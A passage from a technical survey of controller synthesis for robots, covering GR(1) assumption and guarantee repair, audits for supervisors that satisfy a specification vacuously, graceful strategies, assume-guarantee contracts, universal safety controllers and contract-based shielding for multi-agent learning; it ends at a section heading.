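Algorithms can search for such assumptions in a loop. They compute a counter-strategy, pick a formula that its runs violate, add the formula as an assumption and solve the game again. At the crossing, every run of the counter-strategy satisfies ◇□occ, so the algorithm can add its negation, □◇¬occ. The formulas usually come from a fixed set of templates, so the search can miss a weaker assumption of a different form.

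In 2008, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Barbara Jobstmann proposed a method that works on the game graph instead. It first forbids as few environment moves as possible. It then adds fairness conditions, which require the environment to make certain moves infinitely often if it has the chance infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of moves for these conditions is computationally hard, so the method finds a set from which it cannot remove any single move.

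Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, aims for assumptions that allow every cooperative behaviour with which the controller could succeed. By this standard, □(occ → ○¬occ) is too strict because it excludes people who stand in B for three steps and then leave, even though the robot could still do its job with them around. Nayak also uses these assumptions as the basis for contracts that several components negotiate.

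Weakness alone is a poor criterion for choosing an assumption, though. The engineer could assume that the robot visits A and C infinitely often. This assumption places no limits on what people do and makes the specification realisable, but the robot can then break it by parking in A, and it no longer has to visit C. The environment must be able to satisfy a useful assumption whatever the controller does.

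### Weakening the guarantees

If people might really stay on B forever, no true assumption will make the original task achievable, and the engineer has to weaken a guarantee. Deleting the requirement to visit C would let the robot park in A. A less drastic change is to replace the two recurring goals with

□◇(inC ∨ occ) and □◇(inA ∨ occ).

Each goal now has an exception for steps at which people occupy B. The specification is realisable without any assumption. If people stop using B, the robot has to shuttle between A and C as before.

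The exception is broad enough that a robot can meet both goals without ever leaving A. This happens if people occupy B at every second step, because the exception then applies infinitely often. The original contract would have required the robot to cross in this case, since B is also free infinitely often.

### Adapting a specification after deployment

A specification can also turn out to be faulty during operation, when the environment does something that the assumptions exclude. Georgescu and colleagues treat this as an adaptation problem. The input is a realisable specification and a recorded run that violates its assumptions. A solution is a new specification that meets four conditions:

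1. The recorded run satisfies the new assumptions.
2. The new assumptions are weaker than the old ones.
3. The new guarantees are the same as the old ones or weaker.
4. The new specification is realisable.

Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets all four conditions, so the difficulty is choosing a good solution. If two solutions have equivalent assumptions, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with stronger guarantees, because it keeps more of the original intent.

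Georgescu and colleagues use the example of the arbiter mentioned earlier, whose original specification assumes that it is always on. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while it is off. When someone switches it off, an earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues deletes both this assumption and the rule against granting while off. The repaired arbiter therefore ignores whether it is on. Georgescu and colleagues attribute this to the method searching too few kinds of formula and stopping at the first workable answer. Their own search also includes recurring conditions, so it can find the assumption that the arbiter is on infinitely often, which lets the specification keep every guarantee.

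They also mention a repair that the older method can find and that likewise keeps every guarantee. It assumes that the arbiter is on whenever it grants a request, which is logically equivalent to the rule that the arbiter grants nothing while off. If someone switches the arbiter off permanently, it can answer a request only by breaking both the rule and the assumption at once. A solver can therefore accept this specification only if it excuses the controller from its guarantees when the controller itself breaks the assumption. The recurring assumption does not have this problem, because whoever operates the switch can satisfy it without the arbiter's help.

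The search alternates between a learning program, which proposes weaker formulas, and a synthesis tool, which checks whether the result is realisable. Georgescu and colleagues tested it on five case studies from the literature. It consistently did better than a simpler algorithm that drops the violated assumptions and any guarantees that can no longer be achieved, and found adaptations that preserved all the original guarantees. Similar repairs can update a shield while the agent it constrains is still learning.

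### Meeting the specification without delivering

The arbiter's questionable repair shows how a controller can profit from a broken assumption. At the crossing, a harmless-looking observation is enough to cause the same trouble. Suppose the engineer notices that people on the crossing stop to look at a robot waiting beside it. The engineer keeps the assumption that B is free infinitely often and adds a step condition for the environment:

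(occ ∧ ¬inB) → ○occ

Under this condition, an occupied B stays occupied while the robot waits in A or C. The solver still reports that the specification is realisable. If people step onto B at step 1, however, the robot has to stay in A, and the new condition keeps the people on B while it waits. B is never free again, so the recurring assumption fails and the robot no longer has to visit C. The robot therefore meets the specification even though it waits forever and makes no delivery.

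A specification is well-separated if the controller can never force the environment to break an assumption. Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert developed a test for this that uses a second game. The assumptions stay the same, but the controller may start anywhere and make any move. Its recurring goal is "false", which it can never reach, so it can win only by making the environment break an assumption. The solver computes the controller's winning states with the usual GR(1) fixpoint. The specification fails the test if the environment's permitted behaviour can lead to one of these states.

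For the crossing, the winning states are A1 and C1, in which the robot is in A or C and people occupy B. The robot stays where it is, and the people cannot leave. When B is free, the people can avoid being trapped by never entering B. They can also escape from B1, where the robot and people are both in B, because the new condition does not apply there. The test has to consider B1 because it ignores the robot's safety rules. Since people can reach A1 in one step, the specification is not well-separated.

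The test can also search for a small set of assumptions that cause the failure. Here the set contains the step condition about people who stop to look and the recurring assumption that B becomes free. Deleting either one lets the specification pass the test, but no controller exists without the recurring assumption, so the engineer should delete or weaken the step condition.

### From robot software to synthesised supervisors

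*Realizability Is Not Enough*, published in September 2026 by a team at Christopher Newport University, examines how such faults arise in larger robot specifications. The team built an open-source pipeline that produces supervisors for FlexBE, which runs robot behaviours as state machines on ROS 2, a robot software framework.

A supervisor controls the robot by calling capabilities such as "move to a room" or "grab an item", rather than by controlling motors directly. It calls them one at a time and waits for each to report completion or failure. In the synthesis game, the controller chooses the capability and the environment chooses the outcome. Each step of the game covers one call, however long the robot takes to carry it out.

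The pipeline works as follows:

1. When it starts, it builds a catalogue of the robot's capabilities from the installed software and a configuration file, which can list preconditions, effects and parameters.
2. For each task, it generates a GR(1) specification. The engineer adds rules specific to the task, for example that the robot must be in the same place as an item to grab it.
3. It can run the well-separation test. In the experiments, a failed test produced a warning but did not stop the process.
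4. The GR(1) solver slugs looks for a strategy.
5. An audit checks the strategy for structural defects. If it confirms one, the process stops.
6. A reduction step merges equivalent states. The team proved that this does not change the sequence of calls.
7. The pipeline translates the result into a FlexBE state machine.

The team used four domains: a coffee machine; a puzzle in which a farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers; a simulated household robot that brings butter and bread to a dining table; and a quadcopter that flies through four gates. The coffee machine has versions with and without failures, and the household has versions with and without the fridge and pantry doors modelled, which gives six comparisons.

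The team also compared two encodings of the calls. The one-hot encoding has a separate Boolean variable for each capability and for each of its outcomes. The enumerated encoding stores the current capability's number in binary and shares the outcome variables among all capabilities. For the quadcopter's 51 capabilities, the enumerated encoding replaces 51 activation variables with six, and 84 input variables with two.

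### Two ways to specify retries

If every call can fail every time, no supervisor can guarantee success. The specification therefore has to state that repeated attempts eventually work. The team tried two formulations of this.

**Fair-Outcome** puts the requirement on the environment. For each capability that can fail, it assumes

□◇(called → ○completed).

This formula has a loophole, because the implication is true whenever the supervisor is not calling the capability. In the river puzzle and the household, the supervisor has to log every failed move before it tries again. The environment can make every move fail and still satisfy the assumption during the logging steps, so no supervisor can guarantee the task. The coffee machine can retry immediately, so if it keeps calling the grinder, for example, there are no logging steps between calls and the environment must eventually report completion.

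The obvious repair is a pending bit, which turns on when the supervisor calls a capability and turns off only when the capability completes. The assumption becomes

□◇(pending → ○completed).

Logging steps no longer satisfy it, but the supervisor can now skip the retry after a single failure. The bit then stays on forever, and the environment cannot report completion because nothing is calling the capability. This violates the assumption, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal. Unlike the robot at the crossing with curious pedestrians, which had no choice but to wait, the supervisor could have tried again.

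**System-Goal** leaves the environment without any recurring assumption and changes the supervisor's goal to

□◇(goal ∨ a call has just failed).

This has the same form as the weakened crossing guarantee, which makes an exception when B is occupied. The supervisor cannot make a call fail, so it cannot trigger the exception by itself. The specification requires it to reach the goal if only finitely many calls fail, but not if failures continue forever, even with many successes in between.

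### Results on the six comparisons

The table shows what the pipeline produced with each formulation. "Trap" means that slugs found a strategy but the audit rejected it because part of it could never reach the goal.

| Task | System-Goal | System-Goal with pending bit | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with pending bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, no failures | supervisor | supervisor | supervisor | supervisor |
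| Coffee, with failures | supervisor | supervisor | supervisor | supervisor |
| Two rivers | supervisor | supervisor | unrealisable | supervisor |
| Household, no doors | supervisor | supervisor | unrealisable | trap |
| Household, with doors | supervisor | supervisor (enumerated only) | unrealisable (enumerated only) | trap (enumerated only) |
| Quadcopter | supervisor | supervisor | supervisor | trap |

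Only System-Goal without a pending bit produced an executable supervisor for all six under both encodings. Fair-Outcome without the bit failed wherever the supervisor had to log a failed move and then needed the move to succeed. It still worked for the quadcopter because that specification also counts a programmed abort as reaching the goal. With the bit, Fair-Outcome let the household and quadcopter supervisors abandon their tasks. System-Goal with the bit has no known defect, but its one-hot version for the household with doors did not finish within ten hours. For the coffee machine without failures, all formulations are equivalent.

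System-Goal did well partly because it requires less. When failures never end, it accepts supervisors that Fair-Outcome was meant to rule out. Its practical advantage is that only the environment can trigger the exception, whereas the pending bit lets the supervisor control it.

The next table gives results for System-Goal without a pending bit. The times cover only deciding whether a supervisor exists. The state counts are those after merging.

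| Task | Time, one-hot | Time, enumerated | States, one-hot | States, enumerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, no failures | 0.08 ms | 0.05 ms | 3.5 | 4 |
| Coffee, with failures | 2.1 ms | 0.06 ms | 3 | 4 |
| Two rivers | 54 ms | 91 ms | 23 | 23 |
| Household, no doors | 449 s | 149 s | 19 | 19 |
| Household, with doors | 25,842 s | 235 s | 27 | 27 |
| Quadcopter | 19.7 s | 9.3 s | 76.7 | 106 |

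Most figures are averages over 20 or 40 random orders of the variables, which is why the numbers of states are fractional. The enumerated encoding was faster in five of the six comparisons. For the household with doors, it took about four minutes instead of more than seven hours, but each encoding was run only once. Other settings for the decision diagrams raised the enumerated time from 235 to 3,680 seconds. Across 22 variable orders, the slowest run took 99 times as long as the fastest. It is plausible that the enumerated encoding is faster, but the size of the difference could be very different under other conditions.

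The number of states also depends on whether one counts them in the strategy or in the finished FlexBE machine. The enumerated quadcopter strategy has more states after merging than the one-hot version, but its FlexBE machine can have fewer. In one pair of runs, the enumerated version's machine had 54 states and the one-hot version's had 69, because many of the enumerated strategy's states only recorded that the mission had ended.

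### Auditing the strategy

The household without doors shows why the team checks strategies as well as specifications. With Fair-Outcome and the pending bit, one strategy contains a three-state loop in which the robot repeatedly tries to place an item and never calls the move capability again, although a move is still pending. The strategy is correct under the rules of the game because the environment's assumption about moves fails in this loop, but the robot can never deliver anything from there. This strategy has twelve such traps, and the audit found at least one in each of the 44 strategies for this formulation, which covered both encodings and 22 variable orders.

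The defects were not obvious from the size of the decision diagrams or the solving time. The diagrams for the defective strategies were within 6% of the size of those for the System-Goal versions, and solving took only 1.4 to 2 times as long.

The audit first explores every reachable state of the strategy, tracking which capability has yet to return an outcome. It checks for dead ends, two calls at once, and missing, multiple or unexpected outcomes. To find traps, it then groups the states into strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. A component is a trap if the strategy can loop in it forever and no path from it leads to a loop that contains the goal. The audit's running time grows linearly with the size of the strategy graph.

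A strategy can pass the audit and still never reach its goal, because the audit accepts any loop with an exit towards the goal, even if the robot might never take it. The audit does not check whether the environment's assumptions would eventually force the robot out of the loop. All the System-Goal strategies that became FlexBE machines passed, so the goal stays reachable from every state.

The team also tried to remove the traps by adding a recurring goal that, infinitely often, either nothing is pending or the supervisor calls the pending capability. In the household test, slugs still produced a strategy with the same moves and the same trap. Once the environment's recurring assumption fails, the supervisor no longer has to meet any of its recurring goals, including the new one. The team suggests instead using step conditions to govern retries and abandonment, since these still apply when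 a recurring assumption fails.

Every strategy with a trap came from a specification that had failed the well-separation test, but some specifications that failed it produced no trap. The river puzzle with Fair-Outcome and a pending bit failed the test but gave an acceptable supervisor. In the household without doors, even the System-Goal specifications failed, because of assumptions that the robot never carries two items. The test leaves out the supervisor's own rules, so it allowed the robot to grab a second item, which those rules forbid.

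To check this explanation, the team rewrote these assumptions to restrict the next state instead of the current one. This does not change which runs are possible, because the robot does not start out holding two items. In seven pairs of specifications, the warning about carrying disappeared and the strategies stayed the same. Five of the seven became well-separated. The other two, both with Fair-Outcome and a pending bit, still failed the test and still had their traps. A failed test therefore justifies a closer look but does not prove that the resulting supervisor is useless.

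The well-separation test can also take a long time. Slugs found a strategy for a hand-written specification of the household with doors in a little over an hour, but the test had not finished after twelve hours. Finding a strategy for the quadcopter with Fair-Outcome and a pending bit took more than nine hours with the one-hot encoding. The enumerated version gave no answer within 24 hours on the same computer and took 16.6 hours on a faster one. The audit rejected both strategies.

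### Drone flights

The team flew the PiHawk quadcopter with System-Goal supervisors in both encodings. The pipeline produced each supervisor in under 11 seconds on a fast workstation. The supervisor planned five flight segments, prompted an operator to approve the route, then started the motors, took off, flew through the gates, returned and landed.

PiHawk made more than a dozen flights. On several of them, the external tracking system briefly lost the drone's position, and the onboard software aborted the planned route. Each time, the supervisor received and logged the failure, landed the drone and switched off the motors. Before flying, the team had forced failures in simulation and confirmed that the state machine followed the recovery steps in the audited strategy.

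These flights show that the generated supervisors can run on a real drone and respond to real failures. Their failure rate is unknown because the team did not systematically record how many flights each version made or how they ended. For the quadcopter, the audit counted both "finished" and "failed" as goals, so it checked that the supervisor could always reach a programmed ending, which might be an aborted mission.

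### Controllers that leave the environment a way out

An audit can reject a bad strategy but cannot supply a better one. Other researchers have changed the synthesis algorithm to avoid producing such strategies. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) illustrates the problem with a vacuum-cleaning robot that must visit every room infinitely often, provided every door opens infinitely often. The robot can meet this specification by blocking a door forever.

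They call a strategy graceful if it wins the game and, after every possible history, the environment can still meet all its assumptions. This definition requires the vacuum robot to leave the door clear. It also rules out the household robot's trap, because the environment can no longer complete a move there. For an ordinary GR(1) specification, graceful strategies are the same as the environmentally friendly strategies that Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck introduced in 2019. The 2019 algorithm nests four fixpoints instead of three, but its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

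No graceful strategy exists at the crossing with curious pedestrians, because once people step onto B, nothing the robot is allowed to do will let them leave. The modified algorithm would therefore report failure, whereas the ordinary one returns a controller that makes the robot wait forever. The failure report is useful because the engineer has to correct the assumptions in any case.

### Adapting to broken assumptions

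Even a graceful controller need not meet any recurring goals if the environment breaks an assumption on its own. If one door stays locked, the vacuum robot need not visit any room, even the ones it can reach. Earlier work on robust synthesis aims to preserve as many guarantees as possible when some assumptions fail. Krishna and colleagues show that the straightforward way to combine robustness with gracefulness takes time and memory doubly exponential in the numbers of assumptions and guarantees.

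Before deployment, their alternative computes a graceful strategy for every subset of the assumptions that might hold. The resulting library has 2ᵐ entries for m assumptions, or 1,024 for ten. During operation, the controller estimates which subset holds and increasingly uses the matching strategy.

The estimate must handle recurring assumptions, which no finite observation can confirm or refute. For each one, a monitor keeps a score w, which starts at 1, and a decay rate α. At each step where the assumption's condition holds, the monitor resets w to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ below 1. At each step where it does not hold, the monitor multiplies w by 1 − α. The score therefore decays more slowly after each time the condition holds.

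Suppose a monitor checks whether B is free, with an initial α of 0.5 and λ = 0.9, the values used in the experiments. If people occupy B for the first ten steps, w falls to about 0.001. But if B has already been free 20 times, α has dropped to about 0.06, so ten occupied steps lower w only to about 0.53.

The controller combines these scores into a probability for each subset of assumptions, and at each step it picks a strategy at random according to these probabilities. Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the controller eventually settles on the best strategy for the assumptions that really hold. Until then it may use other strategies, but these make only moves that leave the original specification winnable.

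The proof assumes that the environment is not adversarial. As long as the robot behaves gracefully, its actions must not affect which assumptions hold in the long run. For any fixed robot strategy, the gaps between the times when a condition holds must also be bounded, although the robot need not know the bound. The proof therefore does not cover people who watch the robot and step onto B whenever it approaches, but the usual GR(1) guarantee does, provided they leave B free infinitely often.

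Building the library still takes a lot of computation. The bound on the running time is exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees, and one of its factors is the number of game states raised to the power m + 1, where m is the number of assumptions. For a game with 50 states and three assumptions, this factor is 50⁴, or 6.25 million.

Krishna and colleagues tested a prototype on 12 small games with 12 to 54 states and two or three assumptions each. By comparison, the 37 Boolean variables in the enumerated encoding of the household task without doors can describe more than 100 billion states. The prototype solved all 12 games within an hour and was faster than the straightforward combination on eight. The hardest game took it about 46 minutes, and the straightforward combination did not finish that game within the hour. In simulations against a fixed environment, the controller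 took between 72 and 274 steps on average to put more than 99% of the probability on the right strategy.

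## Dividing a mission into contracts

Krishna and colleagues tested their method on small games because the number of states grows quickly as the mission gets larger. Each added Boolean variable can double the number of states, and each added robot that can occupy three cells triples it. If ten robots share the crossing, each with its own waiting cell on either side, and one more variable records whether people occupy B, the game has 3¹⁰ × 2 = 118,098 states. The worst-case number of CPre computations grows with the square of the number of states, so each added robot can multiply it by nine.

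An engineer can avoid solving the large game by giving each robot its own contract, computing a controller for each contract separately, and proving that the contracts together imply the mission.

### Two robots at the crossing

Suppose a second robot shuttles between cells D and E and also has to pass through B. At each step people move first, then robot 1, then robot 2, and each sees the moves made before its own. The mission assumes that people leave B free infinitely often. Under this assumption, neither robot may be in B at the same time as people or the other robot, and the robots must visit A, C, D and E infinitely often.

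Robot 1 can keep its old contract and ignore robot 2. For robot 2, robot 1 in B is the same kind of obstacle as a person, so robot 2 can use the old crossing controller if "occupied" now means that people or robot 1 are in B. Its contract then assumes that B is infinitely often free of both at once.

Robot 1's contract does not ensure this. If people occupy B at every second step, robot 1 may enter B at each free step and leave when people arrive. People are out of B infinitely often and so is robot 1, but never at the same step, and robot 2 waits forever. The engineer can fix this by giving robot 1 a third recurring goal,

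□◇(¬occ ∧ ¬in₁B),

where in₁B means that robot 1 is in B. Robot 1 must now sometimes let a free step pass, but it can still visit A and C infinitely often.

With this change, the assumption about people lets robot 1 meet its guarantee. That guarantee includes robot 2's assumption, so robot 2 can then meet its own guarantee. The same argument extends to ten robots in a fixed order of priority. Each robot treats people and all robots earlier in the order as obstacles, so all ten can use the same controller, computed from a game with six states.

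Algorithms can also find such missing guarantees. *Compositional Reactive Synthesis for Multi-Agent Systems* (Moarref, 2016) describes two vehicles that must cross the same intersection. The first vehicle's specification only requires it to cross, while the second vehicle must also avoid the first. The second specification is unrealisable because the first vehicle might stop in the intersection forever. Moarref's method uses the counter-strategy to derive the assumption that the first vehicle always eventually leaves, then checks that the first vehicle can guarantee this. It repeats these steps until both specifications are realisable.

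### Refinement, composition and conjunction

Three operations on contracts make this reasoning precise. The definitions below follow *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (Mallozzi, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2023). As before, A and G are sets of behaviours, and each guarantee includes every behaviour outside its assumption.

A contract (A, G) **refines** another contract (A′, G′) if A′ ⊆ A and G ⊆ G′, meaning that it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. Any component M that satisfies (A, G) then also satisfies (A′, G′), because M ∩ A′ ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G ⊆ G′.

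**Composition** gives the contract of two components that run together:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂
A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The second part of A contains the behaviours that the components rule out, so the surroundings do not have to prevent them. This lets one component's guarantee replace another's assumption. Every behaviour of the two robots in which people leave B free infinitely often lies in A. If both guarantees hold, robot 1's third goal ensures that robot 2's assumption holds, so the behaviour lies in A₁ ∩ A₂. If a guarantee fails, the behaviour lies in the second part. The composed contract therefore needs no assumption beyond the one about people, and it refines the mission's contract.

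**Conjunction** combines two contracts for the same component into (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂). The robot that must also recharge could have one contract for shuttling, which assumes that B is free infinitely often, and another for recharging, which assumes the same of the charger. If someone blocks the charger forever, only the recharging contract stops applying, and the robot still has to visit A and C. A single GR(1) formula would no longer require those visits.

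### When each agent relies on the others

Robot 1 needs nothing from robot 2, so the argument about the two robots can start with robot 1. Two cars that meet on a narrow road offer no such starting point, because each keeps to its lane on the assumption that the other does too. This circular reasoning is sound if each contract requires its car to stay in its lane at every step, as long as the other car has done so at all earlier steps. If a car ever left its lane, then at the first step where this happened, the other car would have stayed in its lane at all earlier steps, so the car that left would be breaking its contract.

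The proof requires that any violation happen at a definite step, which is true of safety properties, and that each obligation depend only on what the others did earlier. If each car had to keep to its lane only when the other did so at the same step, both could swerve at once without breaking their contracts, because each contract's assumption would have failed.

Liveness properties do not meet the first condition. Suppose robot 1 guarantees to cross infinitely often if robot 2 does, and robot 2 guarantees the same. If both robots wait forever, they satisfy both contracts, and there is no first step at which either fails. Under the composition formula, the combined assumption is that at least one of the robots crosses infinitely often, which only the robots can bring about. Moarref therefore lists avoiding circular reasoning among the requirements for a decomposition. At the crossing, the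 order of priority prevents circularity, because robot 1 has to cross regardless of what robot 2 does.

### CROME: one controller for each context

Engineers can also divide one robot's mission by context. Mallozzi and colleagues built a tool for this called CROME. In their example, a robot patrols regions r1 and r2 by day and r3 and r4 by night, and must pass through r5 to move between the pairs. It must immediately greet any person it detects and, by day, register them at the next step. When day returns, it must resume its patrol where it left off. A single LTL formula for this mission needs extra variables to record the context and the last region visited.

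CROME arranges the mission as a hierarchy of contracts:

1. The engineer writes each goal as a contract with a context in which it applies. The tool offers 22 patterns for common requirements, such as patrolling places in order.
2. CROME groups the goals by mutually exclusive contexts. Greeting people applies at all times, so it goes into both the day group and the night group.
3. It composes the contracts within each group and joins the groups by conjunction. The result is a graph with the whole mission at the top and the engineer's goals at the bottom.
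4. The LTL solver Strix computes one controller for each context.
5. CROME computes transition controllers, which take the robot from its current region to the one where the next patrol resumes.

When day turns to night, a supervising program freezes the day controller, runs a transition controller, and then resumes the night controller from its last state. Mallozzi and colleagues prove that the robot fulfils the mission if every context has a correct controller, every possible switch has a transition controller, and every transition takes less time than the shortest possible stay in a context. Exactly one context must be active at a time. Each context must also recur infinitely often, or the robot might never get back to some of its goals.

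To determine whether the robot "fulfils the mission" in this theorem, CROME joins all the daytime steps into one sequence, leaves out the transitions, and checks the day contract against the result. If the robot meets someone in the last step of the day, it greets them immediately but registers them only after the day controller resumes. That delay is harmless, but safety conditions are checked the same way. If a robot's transition route led across B, the theorem would not require it to avoid people on the way, so the engineer has to build that rule into the transition controllers as well.

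The evaluation consists of this one example. Synthesis from a single LTL formula took 35.6 seconds and produced a controller with 119 states. CROME took 0.14 seconds to synthesise the day and night controllers, which have 5 and 3 states, 0.54 seconds to build the goal graph, and 0.92 seconds to compute 16 transition controllers. The full process took 1.60 seconds, about 22 times faster than the single-formula synthesis. Mallozzi and colleagues wrote the single formula themselves, and a more compact one might narrow the gap. The number of ordered pairs of contexts grows quadratically, from 2 for two contexts to 90 for ten, and each pair may need several transition controllers.

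### Computing contracts

The formula for composition produces a contract that still includes the signals between the components, but a buyer of the finished system wants a contract about only its external inputs and outputs. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) show how to remove the internal signals when the contracts are in GR(1) form.

A variable p disappears from an assumption through "for every p" and from a guarantee through "there is a p". The exact answer may no longer be a GR(1) formula. One of their examples is

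∀p. (□◇p → □◇(p ∧ s)), which is equivalent to ◇□s.

Suppose that, at the crossing, robot 1 follows a fixed timetable while people come and go as they like. The only way to ensure that B is infinitely often free of both at the same time is for robot 1 eventually to stay out forever. The GR(1) form that the method must return cannot express "eventually forever".

Narter and colleagues therefore use a safe approximation. They treat the initial, step and recurring conditions separately, and in each they replace "p at the next step" with a new variable. The results are ordinary logical formulas over a few consecutive steps, and a constraint solver can eliminate the variables from them. The resulting assumption may be stronger than necessary and the guarantee weaker than necessary, but the contract is always correct.

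Automatic emergency braking illustrates the method. A supervisor chooses a driving mode and a speed command from the distance to an obstacle, the vehicle follows the command to within half a metre per second, and a third component predicts the remaining clearance. The composed contract requires the obstacle to be at least 20 metres away whenever no warning is active, a requirement that appears in none of the three original contracts. It is needed because warnings apply only up to 15 metres, and between 15 and 20 metres the supervisor may choose the moving mode with a command below 2 metres per second, which the vehicle's contract does not accept in that mode.

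The same technique can compute the contract that a missing component must meet, which is called the quotient. Given the vehicle's contract and a safety target for the whole system, the tool derived what any supervisor must do. For example, when an obstacle is d metres away, the supervisor may command a speed of at most d − 1.5 metres per second. Over a one-second step, this leaves a metre of clearance and half a metre for the vehicle's tracking error. The tool also confirmed that the existing supervisor meets the derived contract. Computing both the quotient and the composition of all three components took 0.93 seconds.

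No incorrect results appeared in 16,000 checks on random test problems. Among the non-trivial problems, 35.3% of the computed assumptions and 78.6% of the computed guarantees were exact, so an engineer can expect many computed assumptions to be stricter than necessary. The running time depends mostly on the number of variables to remove. In one family of Boolean problems, it rose from 0.06 seconds for two variables to 27 seconds for six and more than ten minutes for eight. An exact method based on automata took 7.8 seconds for seven variables, compared with 137 seconds for the new method. But the exact method did not finish within five minutes on a problem with six recurring conditions, while the new method took at most 0.36 seconds for up to eight.

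Narter and colleagues start from contracts that engineers have already written for the components, whereas Nayak computes the contracts by a kind of negotiation. Each component has its own goal, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts what each assumes about the others until every component can meet its goal. If the components cooperate, the algorithm finds suitable contracts whenever they exist. If each pursues only its own goal, any contracts the algorithm finds are still correct, but it may miss some.

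### Universal safety controllers

The plant, or physical system under control, often accounts for most of the states. A map of a building may have thousands of cells, while the rule against collisions can be written in one line. *Synthesis of Universal Safety Controllers* (Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues, 2025) computes a controller from the specification alone, then fits it to a particular plant.

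They do this by attaching a condition on the plant, called a prophecy, to every possible move. The prophecy for output α in state q is the set of all plants for which some controller can begin with α in q and satisfy the specification from then on. At the crossing, the plant is the robot's drive and the move might be "enter B". The prophecy holds for a drive that can always leave B at the next step and fails for the slower robot's drive, which cannot. The same universal controller therefore lets the fast robot cross and keeps the slow one out.

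There are infinitely many plants, so the algorithm represents each prophecy as an automaton that reads a plant's whole tree of possible behaviours. This automaton has only two more states than the automaton for the specification. Once the plant is known, a second algorithm explores it step by step and keeps the moves whose prophecies it satisfies. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that this yields a correct controller for every plant that has one, and that the universal controller allows every correct controller for such a plant.

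In the worst case, the method is no faster than ordinary synthesis, because both take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification and linear in the size of the plant. In practice, the method can often ignore much of the plant. In tests where a robot in a maze had to avoid walls and a second robot, the method's running time grew far more slowly with the size of the maze than that of ordinary synthesis. On 68 competition benchmarks with small plants, the two took about the same time.

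If the map changes, the engineer only has to check the prophecies again. Nayak extends this by learning prophecies as short temporal-logic formulas from a few representative plants, so that a program can check them quickly on a new plant during operation. Both versions cover only safety specifications.

### Contracts between learning agents

When several agents learn from reward, a shield can block their unsafe actions, but whether an action is safe may depend on what the others do at the same moment. Suppose two robots wait on opposite sides of B and must choose simultaneously whether to enter. Entering is unsafe only if both do it. If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both have to wait. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses contracts to recover the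 safe options that this rule excludes. If robot 2's contract obliges it to wait, robot 1's shield can let robot 1 enter.

In this work, published in June, a contract consists of one safety formula for each agent. The method accepts a contract only if it passes two tests. The formulas together must imply the safety requirement for the whole team, and the initial state must belong to the largest set W that meets the following condition:

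No agent has broken its formula in any state of W. For each of these states, there are also non-empty sets of actions R¹, …, Rⁿ, one for each agent, such that every combination of actions from these sets leads only to states in W.

This computes the largest safe set as before, but also requires the safe moves to split into a separate list for each agent. Agent i's shield then permits exactly the actions in Rⁱ. The agents rely on one another circularly, which is sound here because the formulas express safety properties and the test covers every combination of permitted actions. The agents need not communicate during operation if each can work out its own list from what it observes.

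Several contracts may pass, and some allow better teamwork than others. During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified contracts in turn and increasingly uses those with the highest team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so each episode runs under a single certified contract.

Adalat and colleagues tested the method in six simulated environments and compared 15 learning algorithms and variants, with three runs of a million steps for each setting.

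| Environment | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Separate shields without contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in a platoon | 12,001 | 22 | possible |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 | possible |
| Joint foraging | 4,097 | 390 | possible |
| Routing on a grid | 4,097 | 81 | impossible |
| Warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | impossible |
| Doors with pressure plates | 2 | 1 | only with a stricter rule |

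In the last environment, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Separate shields cannot ensure this, because a holder might step off its plate, so the comparison used a stricter rule that kept the runner away from the doors. The certified contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, and the runner's shield then lets it through.

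Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as a team under central control. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the earlier search for contracts.

However, Adalat and colleagues gave the search the building blocks of its formulas, such as "this train gives way to that one" and "this holder has not abandoned its plate". The algorithm therefore combined and checked kinds of cooperation that people had already thought of. The safety proof also applies to a finite model of each environment, which must correctly specify the events that can follow each action.

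### What decomposition gives up

A central controller can use any safe combination of actions, but separate shields cannot always do so. For the two robots beside B, three combinations are safe: both wait, only robot 1 enters, or only robot 2 enters. Shields that allowed all three would have to let each robot enter, so they would also allow both to enter together. Any contract therefore has to specify in advance which robot may enter in that situation.

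Dividing a mission by context can rule out solutions too. Suppose a robot can recharge only by day. CROME computes the night controller as if the night never ended, so if the night contract includes the battery, no night controller can keep the robot running. A single controller for the whole mission could charge the robot every day and keep it running through each night, as long as the nights have a maximum length.

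A failed decomposition therefore proves less than a solver's result that the complete specification is unrealisable, because a different division of the mission or a central controller might still work. Nayak notes that the general problem of synthesising controllers for separate components is undecidable, so no algorithm can decide every case, and that practical methods depend on knowing how the components interact.

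More detailed contracts can recover reward that coarse ones lose. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can achieve the best safe team reward if one of the certified contracts permits an optimal team strategy. With sufficiently expressive formulas, a contract could prescribe each agent's optimal action in every situation, but writing it would require already knowing the solution to the undivided problem.

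## From the discrete model to the physical system

In every game so far, the crossing robot has jumped from cell to cell. A real robot's position and speed change continuously, its motors take time to respond, and its camera sometimes misses people. The soundness theorem applies to this robot only if every step of the model matches something the robot can do.

### Cells and moves

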